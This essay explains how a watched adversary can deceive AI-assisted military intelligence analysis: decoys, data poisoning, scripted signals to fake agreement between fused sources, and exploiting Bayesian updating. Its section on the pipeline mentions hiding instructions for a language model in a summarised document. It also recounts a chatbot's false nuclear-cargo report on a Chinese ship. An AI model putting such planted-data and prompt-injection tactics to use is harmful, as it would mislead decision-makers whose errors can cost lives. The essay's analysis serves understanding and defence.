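# Deceiving automated intelligence analysis: planted information and the hidden intent of a watched target

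## How automated intelligence analysis works, and where a target can reach it

Automated intelligence analysis uses software, much of it now built on machine learning, to turn collected data into a judgement about what an adversary has, where it is and what it may do next. Armies, spy agencies and police forces use it because they collect far more satellite images, intercepted messages and public posts than their staff can look at. Deceiving such analysis means arranging the data it receives so that it produces a false judgement, usually in the hope that somebody will act on it. A target can often do this without breaking into a computer, because much of the data comes from the target's own vehicles, its radio traffic, the positions its ships broadcast and what its people write online.

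Even without false data, an observer may see everything a target does and still not know why the target is doing it. Tanks near a border look much the same whether the government that sent them means to invade or to frighten its neighbour into a concession, so even a perfect count by software doesn't show which the government intends.

### One image on its way to a decision

The intelligence pipeline runs from collecting data through detection, fusion and analysis to a report or decision. A decision-support system is software that processes large amounts of data in this pipeline and gives military or intelligence staff assessments or recommendations. The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it, told the Carnegie Endowment that its originator wanted a kind of Google Earth for war, where a user could click white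 dots on a map to get coordinates for targeting. Google did not renew its part in the project, and the originator took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces the spread of Maven. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, and the trial did not go especially well. By 2022, a team of 20 in the same corps was doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as special operations) held licences. The comparison of 20 with 2,000 doesn't show how often the targets were the right ones.

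Only the outline of Maven's role in 2026 is public. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) reports that the US military used Maven for targeting decisions in the war with Iran. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites several people familiar with US operations who say satellite and signals data flowed into contractors' software, where tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude flagged potential targets for commanders.

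*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a hypothetical example of how data moves through such a system. A satellite image reveals concealed vehicles at a site. Intercepted calls between enemy commanders mention military movement in the area, and so do posts by civilians living nearby. The software combines the three sources and puts the site on a ranked list of targets.

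The image enters at collection. Systems like Maven take in sensor reports, imagery and location tracks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also list social media, material pulled straight from the internet and feeds that the military buys from companies. Manson says more than 179 feeds go into Maven, according to GZERO Media (2026). At this stage, an outsider controls what is in the field when the satellite passes and what he says on any channel he assumes is monitored. In some feeds, the target also supplies the data. Ships broadcast their identity and position over a system called AIS, and aircraft over one called ADS-B, so a receiver starts with what the sender chose to transmit. American forces are also watched. The Chinese firm MizarVision, which analyses satellite images together with AIS and ADS-B data, claims on its website to have located US weapons in the Middle East and exposed the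 refuelling patterns of carrier groups, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

Next, a detection model trained on labelled examples searches the image. It scores each part for "truck", "launcher" and so on, and the software passes on whatever scores above a threshold. An analyst may never see an object that scores below the threshold, and so has no particular reason to look for it. An outsider can disguise an object with nets or paint, or use a decoy (an object or signal made to be mistaken for a real one). He can also try to corrupt the training data, which is one form of data poisoning.

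Fusion means combining data from several sensors or sources into one picture. Here the software matches the vehicles, calls and posts by place and time, and their agreement raises confidence in all of them. This is sound as long as the three sources are independent. But a target can create that agreement by parking the trucks, scripting the calls and getting someone to post about a convoy.

Analysis turns claims about vehicles into claims about plans. Statistical models look for patterns and departures from routine, and language models summarise documents and answer questions about them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that a decision-support system could highlight unusual adversary behaviour for a senior commander, assess the risk and suggest how to deter it, which already comes close to judging purpose. Language models were already in use at this stage when Fortune (2024) described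 Osiris, a CIA tool that wrote annotated summaries of public and commercially available data for thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies. Anyone can reach this stage by publishing a page on the open web for such a tool to find, and a target can also repeat a movement until the statistical models classify it as routine.

The next step is the report. In the memo's example, each entry on the target list includes a confidence level, its sourcing and an estimate of harm to civilians. An outsider can do little to influence this step directly, except hide instructions for the language model in a document that it will summarise. The ordinary loss of detail in a summary helps him more, because the summary can omit that a conclusion depends on one intercepted call.

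Formally, a person makes the decision. In a public statement of March 2026, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI tools reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. Once a human has approved a target, Maven automatically sends the target data and fire orders to artillery units. In Manson's account, the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, or about one every 17 seconds over 24 hours. Many people share the work, and processing a target is not the same as striking it, but Manson concludes that the ability to cross-check is eroding. An outsider can influence how much time the staff have to check a target. If watched vehicles start their engines, the staff must decide before the vehicles leave, with whatever checking they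 have done by then.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also describe a cycle in which richer data makes the tools more useful, and more useful tools make their users want more sources. They count the ability to add a new kind of feed during an operation as a strength. It is a strength, but a new feed has no record of reliability, and every added source gives a target another place to plant information.

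### Capability, intent and the vocabulary of deception

A target's capability is what it can do, and its intent is what it has decided or is inclined to do. The hidden vehicles are direct evidence of capability, because they could carry troops to a border. Inferring intent from them requires an argument about why anyone would hide them there.

An observable is anything about a target that a sensor or source can record, such as the heat of an engine or the cargo a ship declares. An indicator is an observable that analysts treat as a sign of a particular plan, such as field hospitals moving forward before an attack. An analyst's training or a model's weights determine which observables count as indicators. A target who works out which ones do knows what to hide and what to show.

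Denial means keeping true information from the observer. Deception means deliberately causing the observer to hold a false belief, usually so that it acts wrongly. A camouflage net over a real launcher is denial, and an inflatable launcher in the next field is deception. Most serious efforts use both, since a fake is more convincing when the real thing is out of sight. Planted data is false or selectively true information placed where the observer is expected to collect it. Selectively true information, such as a genuine order leaked at the right moment without the later order that cancelled it, can mislead as well as a forgery, and no test for forged documents will catch it.

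Many false assessments involve no deception. In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, in The Decoder, reports that investigators identified the central failures as a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange data. Business Today adds that the analyst had flagged years earlier, in a digital tool, that the former naval facility was now a school, but nobody had linked that tool to the main target database. It puts the toll at more than 150 civilians, over 120 of them children. Critics at first suspected AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame human error. Neither explanation involves planted information. The American system already held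 the true information, but fusion failed to bring it to the staff who needed it.

Deception and honest error can produce the same wrong report, and a reader may be unable to tell from the report alone which caused it. But they call for different remedies. Errors from stale data and misread images are more or less random, so a second source will often expose them. A deceiver chooses where to introduce an error, and if he knows what the second source is, he can plant false information there too.

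### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives a full retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot drew on open sources and classified signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as an intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing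 to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

The retellings differ on whether the analyst or the chatbot combined the secret and public material, which affects where the fault lies. In the Indian Express version, the analyst gave the chatbot the mix. If that is right, a person chose the evidence and the software misread it. In Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot itself combined open sources with signals intelligence from government holdings, in which case the analyst may never have looked at the pieces separately.

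Automation bias, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe it, is over-trust in a machine's output that reduces independent checking. They expect it to be worst where a system combines several analytical steps into a single recommendation and the work moves fast. The ship case fits that description closely, because one query covered reading the manifest, comparing it with other sources and drawing the conclusion. The second use of AI then put the finding in front of people who had never used the chatbot and had no machine output to question. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that the finding went out in the standard format of an official report, which decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

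Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the models' output even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender" (Defense One, 2026). This finding concerns language model users in general, and intelligence analysts have training and procedures that most users lack.

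Automation bias is the most natural interpretation of the ship case, but it is still an interpretation. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, no information exists on which checks the assessment went through, or on whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a misreading. Some officials told CNN that AI adoption was putting analysts under pressure to produce faster, and an analyst who doubts the machine but has no time to check will send out the same report as one who believes it. A check did work in the end, though it came very late.

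The story also rests on less evidence than the coverage suggests. CNN had four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Papers in India, Israel and Singapore all took the story from CNN, so a program that counted articles would treat a single report as widely confirmed.

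None of these accounts mentions a deceiver. But people outside the US military write ships' manifests, so someone who wanted American forces to board that ship could have tried to word its manifest in a way that a chatbot would misread. Experiments would be needed to find out whether this would work.

### What outsiders get to see

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and they differ in what they can settle. Formal theory shows what a rational deceiver and observer would do under stated assumptions. Historical cases, some with archives from both sides, show how people deceived other people. Reporting from current wars covers what armies built, displayed and shot at. Laboratory experiments show how particular models, mostly ones researchers can access, respond to altered images or planted text. Other experiments test how well people and machines read intentions. Policy papers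 use all of this evidence to draw conclusions about military systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways do so cautiously, saying that researchers have observed the technical failure modes they describe in experimental settings and that these could plausibly affect military systems.

Outsiders rarely get a record linking what a deployed classifier took in during a real deception to the score it gave and what its users then did. The deceiver knows what he put on show but seldom how the other side's software scored it. The operator has the scores but may not know which inputs were fake, and has every reason to keep quiet after finding out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who had more direct access to Maven than to any other system of its kind, say that security classification limits their view of what is in use. A photograph of a wrecked decoy proves that somebody fired at it, but not whether a classifier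 or a tired operator mistook it for a real launcher, or whether a crew with missiles to spare fired in case it was real.

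## Why the same behaviour can serve different intentions

Even if an analyst knew which inputs were real and which were fake, she would still have to work out why the target acted as it did. Sensors don't record reasons, so she has to infer them from the target's behaviour. How much she can infer depends on how differently the target would behave if it had another reason.

### How far one observation should move an estimate

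Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 2% chance of attack becomes odds of 2 to 98. The observer multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

new odds of attack = old odds of attack × (probability of the observation if the target plans an attack ÷ probability of the observation if it doesn't)

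Say an army puts the chance that its neighbour is planning an attack at 2%, and then sees the neighbour hold a large exercise near the border. Its analysts think they would see such an exercise with probability 0.9 if the neighbour were planning an attack, and 0.3 if it weren't. (The numbers here and in the later examples are illustrative.) The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the odds go from 2:98 to 6:98. The chance that the neighbour is planning an attack is now 6 in 104, or about 5.8%.

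So even though an exercise nearly always comes before an attack, seeing one leaves the chance of attack below 6%. Attacks are rare and exercises are fairly common, so most exercises lead to nothing. Analysts who report that the exercise is "consistent with an attack" are correct, but they are reporting only the 0.9 probability of an exercise when an attack is planned. The estimate depends just as much on the 0.3 probability of an exercise when no attack is planned.

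The neighbour can change that 0.3 by drilling more often. If the analysts would then see an exercise with probability 0.9 whether or not an attack is coming, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 2%. Hamas, for instance, exercised repeatedly before it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Better sensors don't help, because the same tanks would be there in either case.

### When the target controls the channel

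The analysts then read the neighbour's radio traffic, which sounds calm. They put the probability of a calm message at 0.2 before an attack and 0.8 otherwise, which gives a likelihood ratio of one quarter. Starting again from 2%, one calm message cuts the estimate to about 0.5%. If they treat ten calm messages as independent, they multiply the odds by one quarter ten times, and the estimate falls to about 2 in 100 million. To get back to even odds, they would then need 17 separate observations, each as strong as evidence of an attack as the border exercise was at first.

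But suppose the neighbour knows it is being monitored. Before an attack it plants calm messages, so that each message is calm with probability 0.95. The true likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.19, and one calm message should have raised the estimate slightly, from 2% to about 2.4%. Ten should have raised it to about 10% if the neighbour wrote each one separately, because genuine peacetime traffic includes some grumbling and alarm. Ten calm messages in a row would occur only about 11% of the time in peace, against 60% of the time before an attack. If one officer wrote all ten from a single script, they provide no more evidence than one message, and the estimate should be about 2.4%.

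The analysts' estimate is therefore too low by a factor of about five after one message and more than a million after ten. More data from a channel the target controls can make the error worse, because the analysts make the same mistake with every message and multiply the results together.

Even mild suspicion would prevent most of this. If the analysts had allowed just a 10% chance that the neighbour controls the channel and would plant calm messages before an attack, the ten messages would have lowered their estimate of an attack from 2% to about 1.1%. Under their original assumptions, the chance of seeing ten calm messages before an attack was one in ten million, so planting soon becomes the only plausible explanation for them if an attack is coming. But suspicion also takes away most of the channel's value when it is honest, since ten true messages now reassure the analysts very little.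 A program that scores messages one at a time and adds up the scores doesn't account for this suspicion unless its designers build it in.

### Pooling and the cost of a signal

Game theorists study this situation as a signalling game. One player, the sender, knows its own intention and chooses an action. The other player sees the action but not the intention, revises its beliefs and responds. If senders with different intentions choose different actions, the observer can tell them apart. If they all behave the same way, they are pooling, and the observer learns nothing about their intentions from their behaviour. The neighbour that drills all year round, whether or not it plans an attack, is pooling.

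An attacker will behave like a peaceful state only if it gains more from surprise than it loses through the imitation. Suppose surprise is worth 10 units to the attacker. If it loses 3 units by behaving like a peaceful state, it will do so. But suppose that peaceful states keep their bridging equipment far from the border, and that leaving it there would delay the attacker once the war begins, a loss of 15 units. The attacker will then move the equipment forward and reveal its intent. An observer can therefore rely only on behaviour that would disadvantage an attacker more than a peaceful state.

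A state planning an attack will say whatever a peaceful state would say. Game theorists call statements that take almost no effort to make cheap talk, and they have found that it can sometimes be informative even between enemies. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) presents a model in which cheap talk can change adversaries' beliefs about each other's intentions. A threatened state in the model can do more than back down or stand firm. It might, for instance, find new allies, build arms or strike first. A threat can provoke any of these responses, which is presumably why a state doesn't make one lightly. Wars can also happen in the model because a resolved state doesn't reveal its intentions, even though it could and doing so would avoid the war, so silence isn't good evidence of peaceful intent either.

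Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs, by paying up front for something like mobilising troops, or tie their hands, by making a public commitment that voters at home will punish them for breaking. A sunk cost is gone whether or not war follows, so a bluffer who badly wants a concession might pay it too. Slantchev argues that scholars dismissed mobilisation as a signal because they looked only at its sunk cost, and that military moves also tie hands. For example, they can make a war easier to win, which makes backing down less attractive. If that is right, mobilisation is evidence of intent and can also change it.

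The cost of a signal also affects whether people believe it. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports experiments in which each of four kinds of costly signal could make the sender more credible when its cost was high, and one could do so even when its cost was low. This result is useful to a deceiver as well, because it concerns when people believe a signal, not when they should.

Most of this theory is about a state that wants others to believe its threats or promises. A state planning a surprise would rather not send any signal, so the analyst has to look for things it can't help revealing. The political scientist Robert Jervis's distinction between signals and indices, from his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, fits this case better. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that signals are indications of intention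 that an actor can give "on the cheap". Indices are evidence about an actor's future behaviour that can't easily be faked, because faking it would take too much sacrifice or because it is too much a part of what the actor is. A foreign ministry's statement is a signal, while the amount of fuel in an army's forward depots is closer to an index because the army can't attack without it.

An observer treats evidence as an index if he thinks the target can't manipulate it, but he may be wrong. A ship's broadcast position is a signal, because the crew can change it, yet software that plots it alongside radar tracks may in effect treat it as an index. A deceiver who learns to fake an index gains more from it than from any statement, because the observer has stopped questioning it.

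Observers also disagree about which evidence to trust. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests influence which indicators people find credible, and predicts that political leaders and intelligence services will read the same adversary differently. For example, an intelligence service may treat a fuel depot as decisive evidence of intent, while the minister who reads its report gives the depot little weight.

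### Learning goals from behaviour

Inferring goals from actions is hard even when nobody is trying to deceive. Machine learning researchers call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. They describe an agent's world as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, and a reward function gives a number for how much the agent values each state or action. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the reward function from a policy, while ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find the best policy for a known reward function.

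Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A key difficulty they identified is that a great many reward functions usually fit an agent's policy, even if the agent behaves perfectly and the observer sees the whole policy. A reward function fits if, in every state, the agent's action leads to at least as much expected reward, now and later, as any alternative. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, since no action is then better than any other.

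Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates. One is to prefer the reward that makes the observed policy beat its rivals by the widest margin. Another, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, is a penalty that pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states. These rules produce an answer, but researchers choose them rather than deriving them from the data. Suppose a convoy drives to a border depot every night. Its commander may be stocking up for an attack, trying to let satellites see the trucks, or using up a training budget before the end of the year. Watching the convoy for a thousand nights won't show which explanation is right if all three predict a trip every night.

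Watching a target under different conditions might reveal its intent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can recover an agent's reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect its behaviour, by watching it act in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors (how much less the agent values later rewards). Their proof covers agents whose choices include a particular kind of randomness. In the border case, a government could grant the concession that the neighbour is demanding. A neighbour that was bluffing should then send its troops home, while one that planned to invade should keep them there. But few governments would concede that much just to get information, and an invader that recognised the test could withdraw its troops for a month.

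The observer also has to assume something about how goals turn into actions. A common assumption is that the agent is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that it chooses an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward it can expect after that action. Such an agent makes random mistakes, but makes serious ones less often. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that real people don't behave like this and that no realistic model of them will be free of error. It cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, though better models reduced the errors. It also cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about which options the agent had can be catastrophic. An analyst would make this kind of mistake if she concluded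 that a general avoided the short road out of restraint, when the general knew it was mined.

Skalse and Abate add that a system that only has to imitate an agent doesn't need the agent's true goal and can work well with the wrong reward function. Likewise, software can predict the nightly convoy correctly for months without correctly identifying its purpose. Those correct predictions are little evidence of whether the software will detect that the convoy is about to do something else.

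### The argument that any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extended the problem by dropping the assumption that the agent is even roughly rational. They treat behaviour as the result of a hidden reward function R and a hidden planner p, which is the procedure, with all its biases, that the agent uses to turn its reward into a policy π. So p(R) = π, and the observer sees only π. To simplify the argument, they assume the observer already knows π perfectly and can't learn anything from further watching.

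Any reward function R fits the agent's behaviour, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores R and always produces the agent's policy, π.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. They then construct three absurd pairs that are all short:

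- an agent that wants nothing and follows π anyway
- an agent that wants only to do what π prescribes, and always takes the best immediate action
- an agent that wants only to avoid doing what π prescribes, and always takes the worst immediate action

Each of these needs only a few more lines than a program that produces π, so none is much longer than the shortest possible explanation.

The true explanation of an agent's behaviour also has a reversed version, which flips the sign of every reward and changes the planner so that it does for any reward what the real planner would do for the opposite one. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour is identical, and the program is barely longer. For example, a general who wants to win and plans well gives the same orders as one who wants to lose but always mistakenly picks the plan best suited to winning.

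The last step of the argument is that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

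Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A complicated mind might be the shortest possible source of complicated behaviour, in which case the reasonable explanation would be the shortest available despite being long. The argument also seems to prove too much. Physicists explain events using laws and starting conditions, and one could construct absurd pairs of those as well, but most people still accept simplicity as a guide to the laws of physics.

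This objection doesn't affect the reversed explanation, which depends only on the two changes cancelling. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an informal commentary on the result, calls such sets of preferences "prediction-identical". Their likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible observation, so no observation can change the odds between them. The observer is in the same position as under pooling, although here nobody had to arrange it.

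Yet people judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and say that observation alone can't supply them. Experiments on goal recognition can measure how accurately people judge goals.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much can be inferred from modest assumptions. They simulated agents with human-like failings, such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, moving around a small grid with places worth reaching and places worth avoiding. A neural network then had to learn both how the agents planned and what their goals were.

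Shah and colleagues first assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the reversed agent, so they added a second assumption. In one version, the agent is close to optimal. In another, the observer already knows the agent's goals in some tasks and can study its habits there. Learning the agents' biases could then give better inferences than assuming the wrong biases, but the gain was small compared with the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, such systems will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

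An intelligence analyst makes similar assumptions when she supposes that a general staff is competent and will plan this campaign much as it planned the last one. Assuming competence rules out a general who wants to lose, but it doesn't separate an invader from a bluffer, because both can be competent. The simulated agents also had no audience. A target that knows it is being watched chooses its visible actions partly for their effect on the observer, and a model that omits this reason will attribute the behaviour to something else.

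Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, treat recognising an opponent's intent and discovering his deceptions as separate problems. They describe CADET, a planning tool for US Army ground operations that anticipated enemy reactions but had no way to handle deception. Nine officers graded its plans and those of human staff without knowing which were which, and gave the software an average of 4.2 out of 10 and the humans 4.4. CADET's apparent foresight was largely an illusion, because it worked backwards from key events that a human had entered and didn't look ahead at all. Even so, its plans seemed to parry enemy moves several steps ahead, and the officers never felt that it paid too little attention to the enemy.

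### Secrets and mysteries

These examples assume that the target has a goal for the observer to discover, but sometimes the target hasn't made up its mind. Intelligence writers distinguish secrets, which are facts that somebody knows and is hiding, from mysteries, which are questions that nobody can answer yet. If a general staff has set the date of an attack, the date is a secret that a spy or an intercepted call could reveal. But if a president has sent troops to the border and is waiting to see what the other side offers, whether he will use them is a mystery, because he hasn't decided yet.

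A president who has decided on war and one who hasn't can look the same from outside, and even a well-placed spy may not be able to tell them apart. A spy reading an undecided government's files would find contingency plans, quarrels between advisers and orders to be ready by a certain date. An analyst who assumes that a decision must exist will probably read one into that material. She would do better to give a conditional forecast, for example that an attack is likely if the president gets no concession by spring.

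The observer's own response then helps determine the outcome. If the warning leads the army to reinforce the border, and the president decides against war because of it, the warning will look like a false alarm. Historical data records whether an attack happened, so any government that meant to attack but was deterred counts as a case of peace. Software trained on such data learns to predict attacks, which is not quite the same as recognising intentions.

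An undecided leader has an advantage in deception, too. Nobody can discover a decision he hasn't made, so deciding late works as a form of denial, whatever his reason for waiting. He can also say truthfully that he has no plan to attack.

### Can intent be observed at all?

Askew and Salinas, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, say that surveillance will "never offer a perfect, real-time understanding of intent". Their oldest example is the battle of Cannae in 216 BCE. The Romans could see almost all of Hannibal's army, including the weaker troops that he had put in the centre. They attacked the centre, and his stronger infantry and cavalry closed in around them. The troops in the centre really were weaker, so what the Romans saw was true, but they misjudged why he had put them there. (The surviving accounts come from writers who knew how the battle ended,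 which may make the plan look tidier than it was.)

Surveillance never gives a perfect understanding of anything, including a target's intent. An intention can't be seen directly, but an observation can still be good evidence of one, so it would be a mistake to conclude that intent can't be observed.

In the example of the army and its neighbour, the 98% chance of no attack can be divided into an 8% chance that the neighbour is bluffing to win a concession and a 90% chance that it is doing nothing unusual. Now the analysts see field hospitals and blood supplies move up to the border. Suppose the chance of this is 0.8 if the neighbour plans an attack, 0.4 if it is bluffing and 0.01 if nothing unusual is going on, since a state would rarely pay for such expensive preparations without a use for them. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling gives 28% for an attack, 56% for a bluff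 and 16% for routine activity. The preparations have raised the chance of attack from 2% to 28%, which is plenty to act on, but a bluff is now the most likely explanation because a determined bluffer will also pay for field hospitals.

Access to a neighbour's plans can help analysts tell an attack from a bluff. Suppose they intercept an order that gives units a time to cross the border. They put the chance of intercepting such an order at 0.3 if the neighbour plans an attack, 0.01 if it is bluffing and 0.001 if neither. Their estimate of the chance of attack rises to about 94%. Intelligence services sometimes get this right, as the US did when it publicly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022.

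But a bluffer would like the other side to read exactly that order. If he knows the channel is insecure and would plant the order with probability 0.2, the chance of attack is only about 43%. The content of the order is the same in both calculations, but the answer depends on whether the neighbour could have known that somebody was reading it. The analysts may be able to investigate that question about the channel separately.

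Analysts may feel pressure to settle on one story when their estimate is 43%. Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, warns that an adversary who anticipates how an analyst will explain events can act to mislead her, and can exploit an explanation she settles on too early. His proposed system accepts an explanation only when its score passes a threshold, which is higher where a mistake would do more harm. Below the threshold, it gives the decision-maker the rival explanations, how plausible each one is, and what evidence would decide between them. He demonstrates this on worked examples from epidemiology and cyber security, so nobody yet knows how well it would work against a real deceiver. The system also assumes that the true explanation can be built from a list of factors supplied in advance. Bayes' rule has a similar limit, because an intention that the analysts never thought of has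 a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

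## How a target who knows it is watched decides what to show

A government planning an attack usually has a fair idea of who is watching and with what. It can't switch off the satellites, so it has to choose whether to hide each thing they might record, leave it in view, or put something false beside it. Most theory about this choice predates machine learning and assumes that a person will look at the result.

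### Hiding the real and showing the false

In 1982 the American scholar Barton Whaley sorted deceptions into six tricks, which EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against disinformation, applies to propaganda. Suppose a neighbouring country wants to move 40 missile launchers to the border. It can hide them in three ways. It can mask them under nets in a forest, repackage them as bakery lorries, or dazzle the observer by putting so much traffic on the roads that nobody can pick them out. It can also show something false in three ways. It can mimic launchers with trucks carrying plywood frames, invent a brigade that exists only as a radio network, or decoy the satellites with a conspicuous exercise on a distant coast.

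Hiding something often means showing something too. If 40 launchers disappear from their garages, the empty garages would warn an observer, so the neighbour parks dummies in them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) advises a planner to decide what the enemy should perceive before choosing what to hide and what to show. The false story should be simple and consistent. It should also be verifiable from other sources, because an observer who fuses several sources will look for agreement between them.

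### Confusing the observer or convincing it

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, describes two kinds of deception. One increases ambiguity, leaving the observer unsure what to believe, and the other misleads the observer by making a single wrong answer convincing.

Suppose the neighbour plans to cross a river by the southern of three bridges, and the defender has nine brigades. To increase ambiguity, the neighbour moves engineers towards all three bridges and mentions each of them on the radio. The defender can't tell which crossing is real and puts three brigades at each bridge, so the attack meets three brigades. To mislead the defender instead, the neighbour shows preparations only at the northern bridge. The defender puts seven brigades there and one at each of the other bridges, so the attack meets one brigade.

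Misleading the defender gains the neighbour more than causing confusion, but it also leaves the neighbour worse off if it fails. If the defender realises that the build-up at the northern bridge is fake, it can ignore that bridge and put four or five brigades at each of the other two. The attack then meets more resistance than if the neighbour had only caused confusion.

Daniel and Herbig expect purely misleading deceptions to be rare, because the observer must be sure enough of the wrong answer to commit everything to it, and prudent commanders keep something in reserve. They place misleading and ambiguity-increasing deceptions at opposite ends of a scale. A plan to mislead often shifts towards ambiguity when the observer puts off choosing, which can still help the attacker. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception*, a US Army manual uses the same two types,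 and ambiguity is expected to delay decisions or paralyse operations.

Daniel and Herbig also separate a deceiver's three aims: to shape what the observer believes, then to influence what it does, and finally to benefit from its actions. They complain that people often call a deception a success when it has only changed what the observer believes. If the defender believes the northern story but has no fuel to move its brigades, the neighbour gains nothing from the deception.

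### Working with what the observer already believes

American deception planners have a rule, called Magruder's principle, that it is easier to reinforce an opponent's existing belief than to change it. They named it after a Confederate general who in 1862 repeatedly marched the same troops past a Union army whose commander already thought he was outnumbered.

Strengthening a belief takes less planted evidence than reversing it, and part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the defender puts the chance of an attack in the north at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and gives each piece of planted evidence a likelihood ratio of 3. One piece pointing north raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. To make the defender as sure of the south as it was of the north, the attacker must shift the odds by a factor of 16, which takes three pieces. Each extra piece costs money and is another chance to make a mistake.

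The rest of the explanation is psychological. In an essay in the same CIA study, Richards Heuer argues that preconceptions influence perception so strongly that people find it extremely hard to escape a deception built on them. This holds even for people who have been warned, because they still favour their first hypothesis and prefer consistent data to complete data. If Heuer is right, the defender doesn't even apply the same likelihood ratio to both kinds of evidence, but accepts a report about the north at face value and looks for reasons to doubt one about the south.

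The principle also restricts the deceiver, because the neighbour has to attack somewhere the defender doesn't expect, which may be the worse road. A defender that knows its own preconceptions can also work out which conclusion a deceiver would encourage, and check the evidence for that conclusion most carefully.

From the 1960s, Soviet researchers, notably Vladimir Lefebvre, developed a related idea called reflexive control. The deceiver models how the opponent sees the situation, what he wants and how he makes decisions, then supplies information that will lead him, by his own reasoning, to the decision the deceiver wants. Suppose the neighbour learns that the defender's staff send the reserve north whenever two of their three main sources report movement there. The neighbour then needs to get two sources to report movement, and it hardly matters whether the defending general is convinced.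 The rule is hard to find out, though. A general may not follow his own doctrine, and he may be modelling the neighbour in return.

### Finding out whether the story has worked

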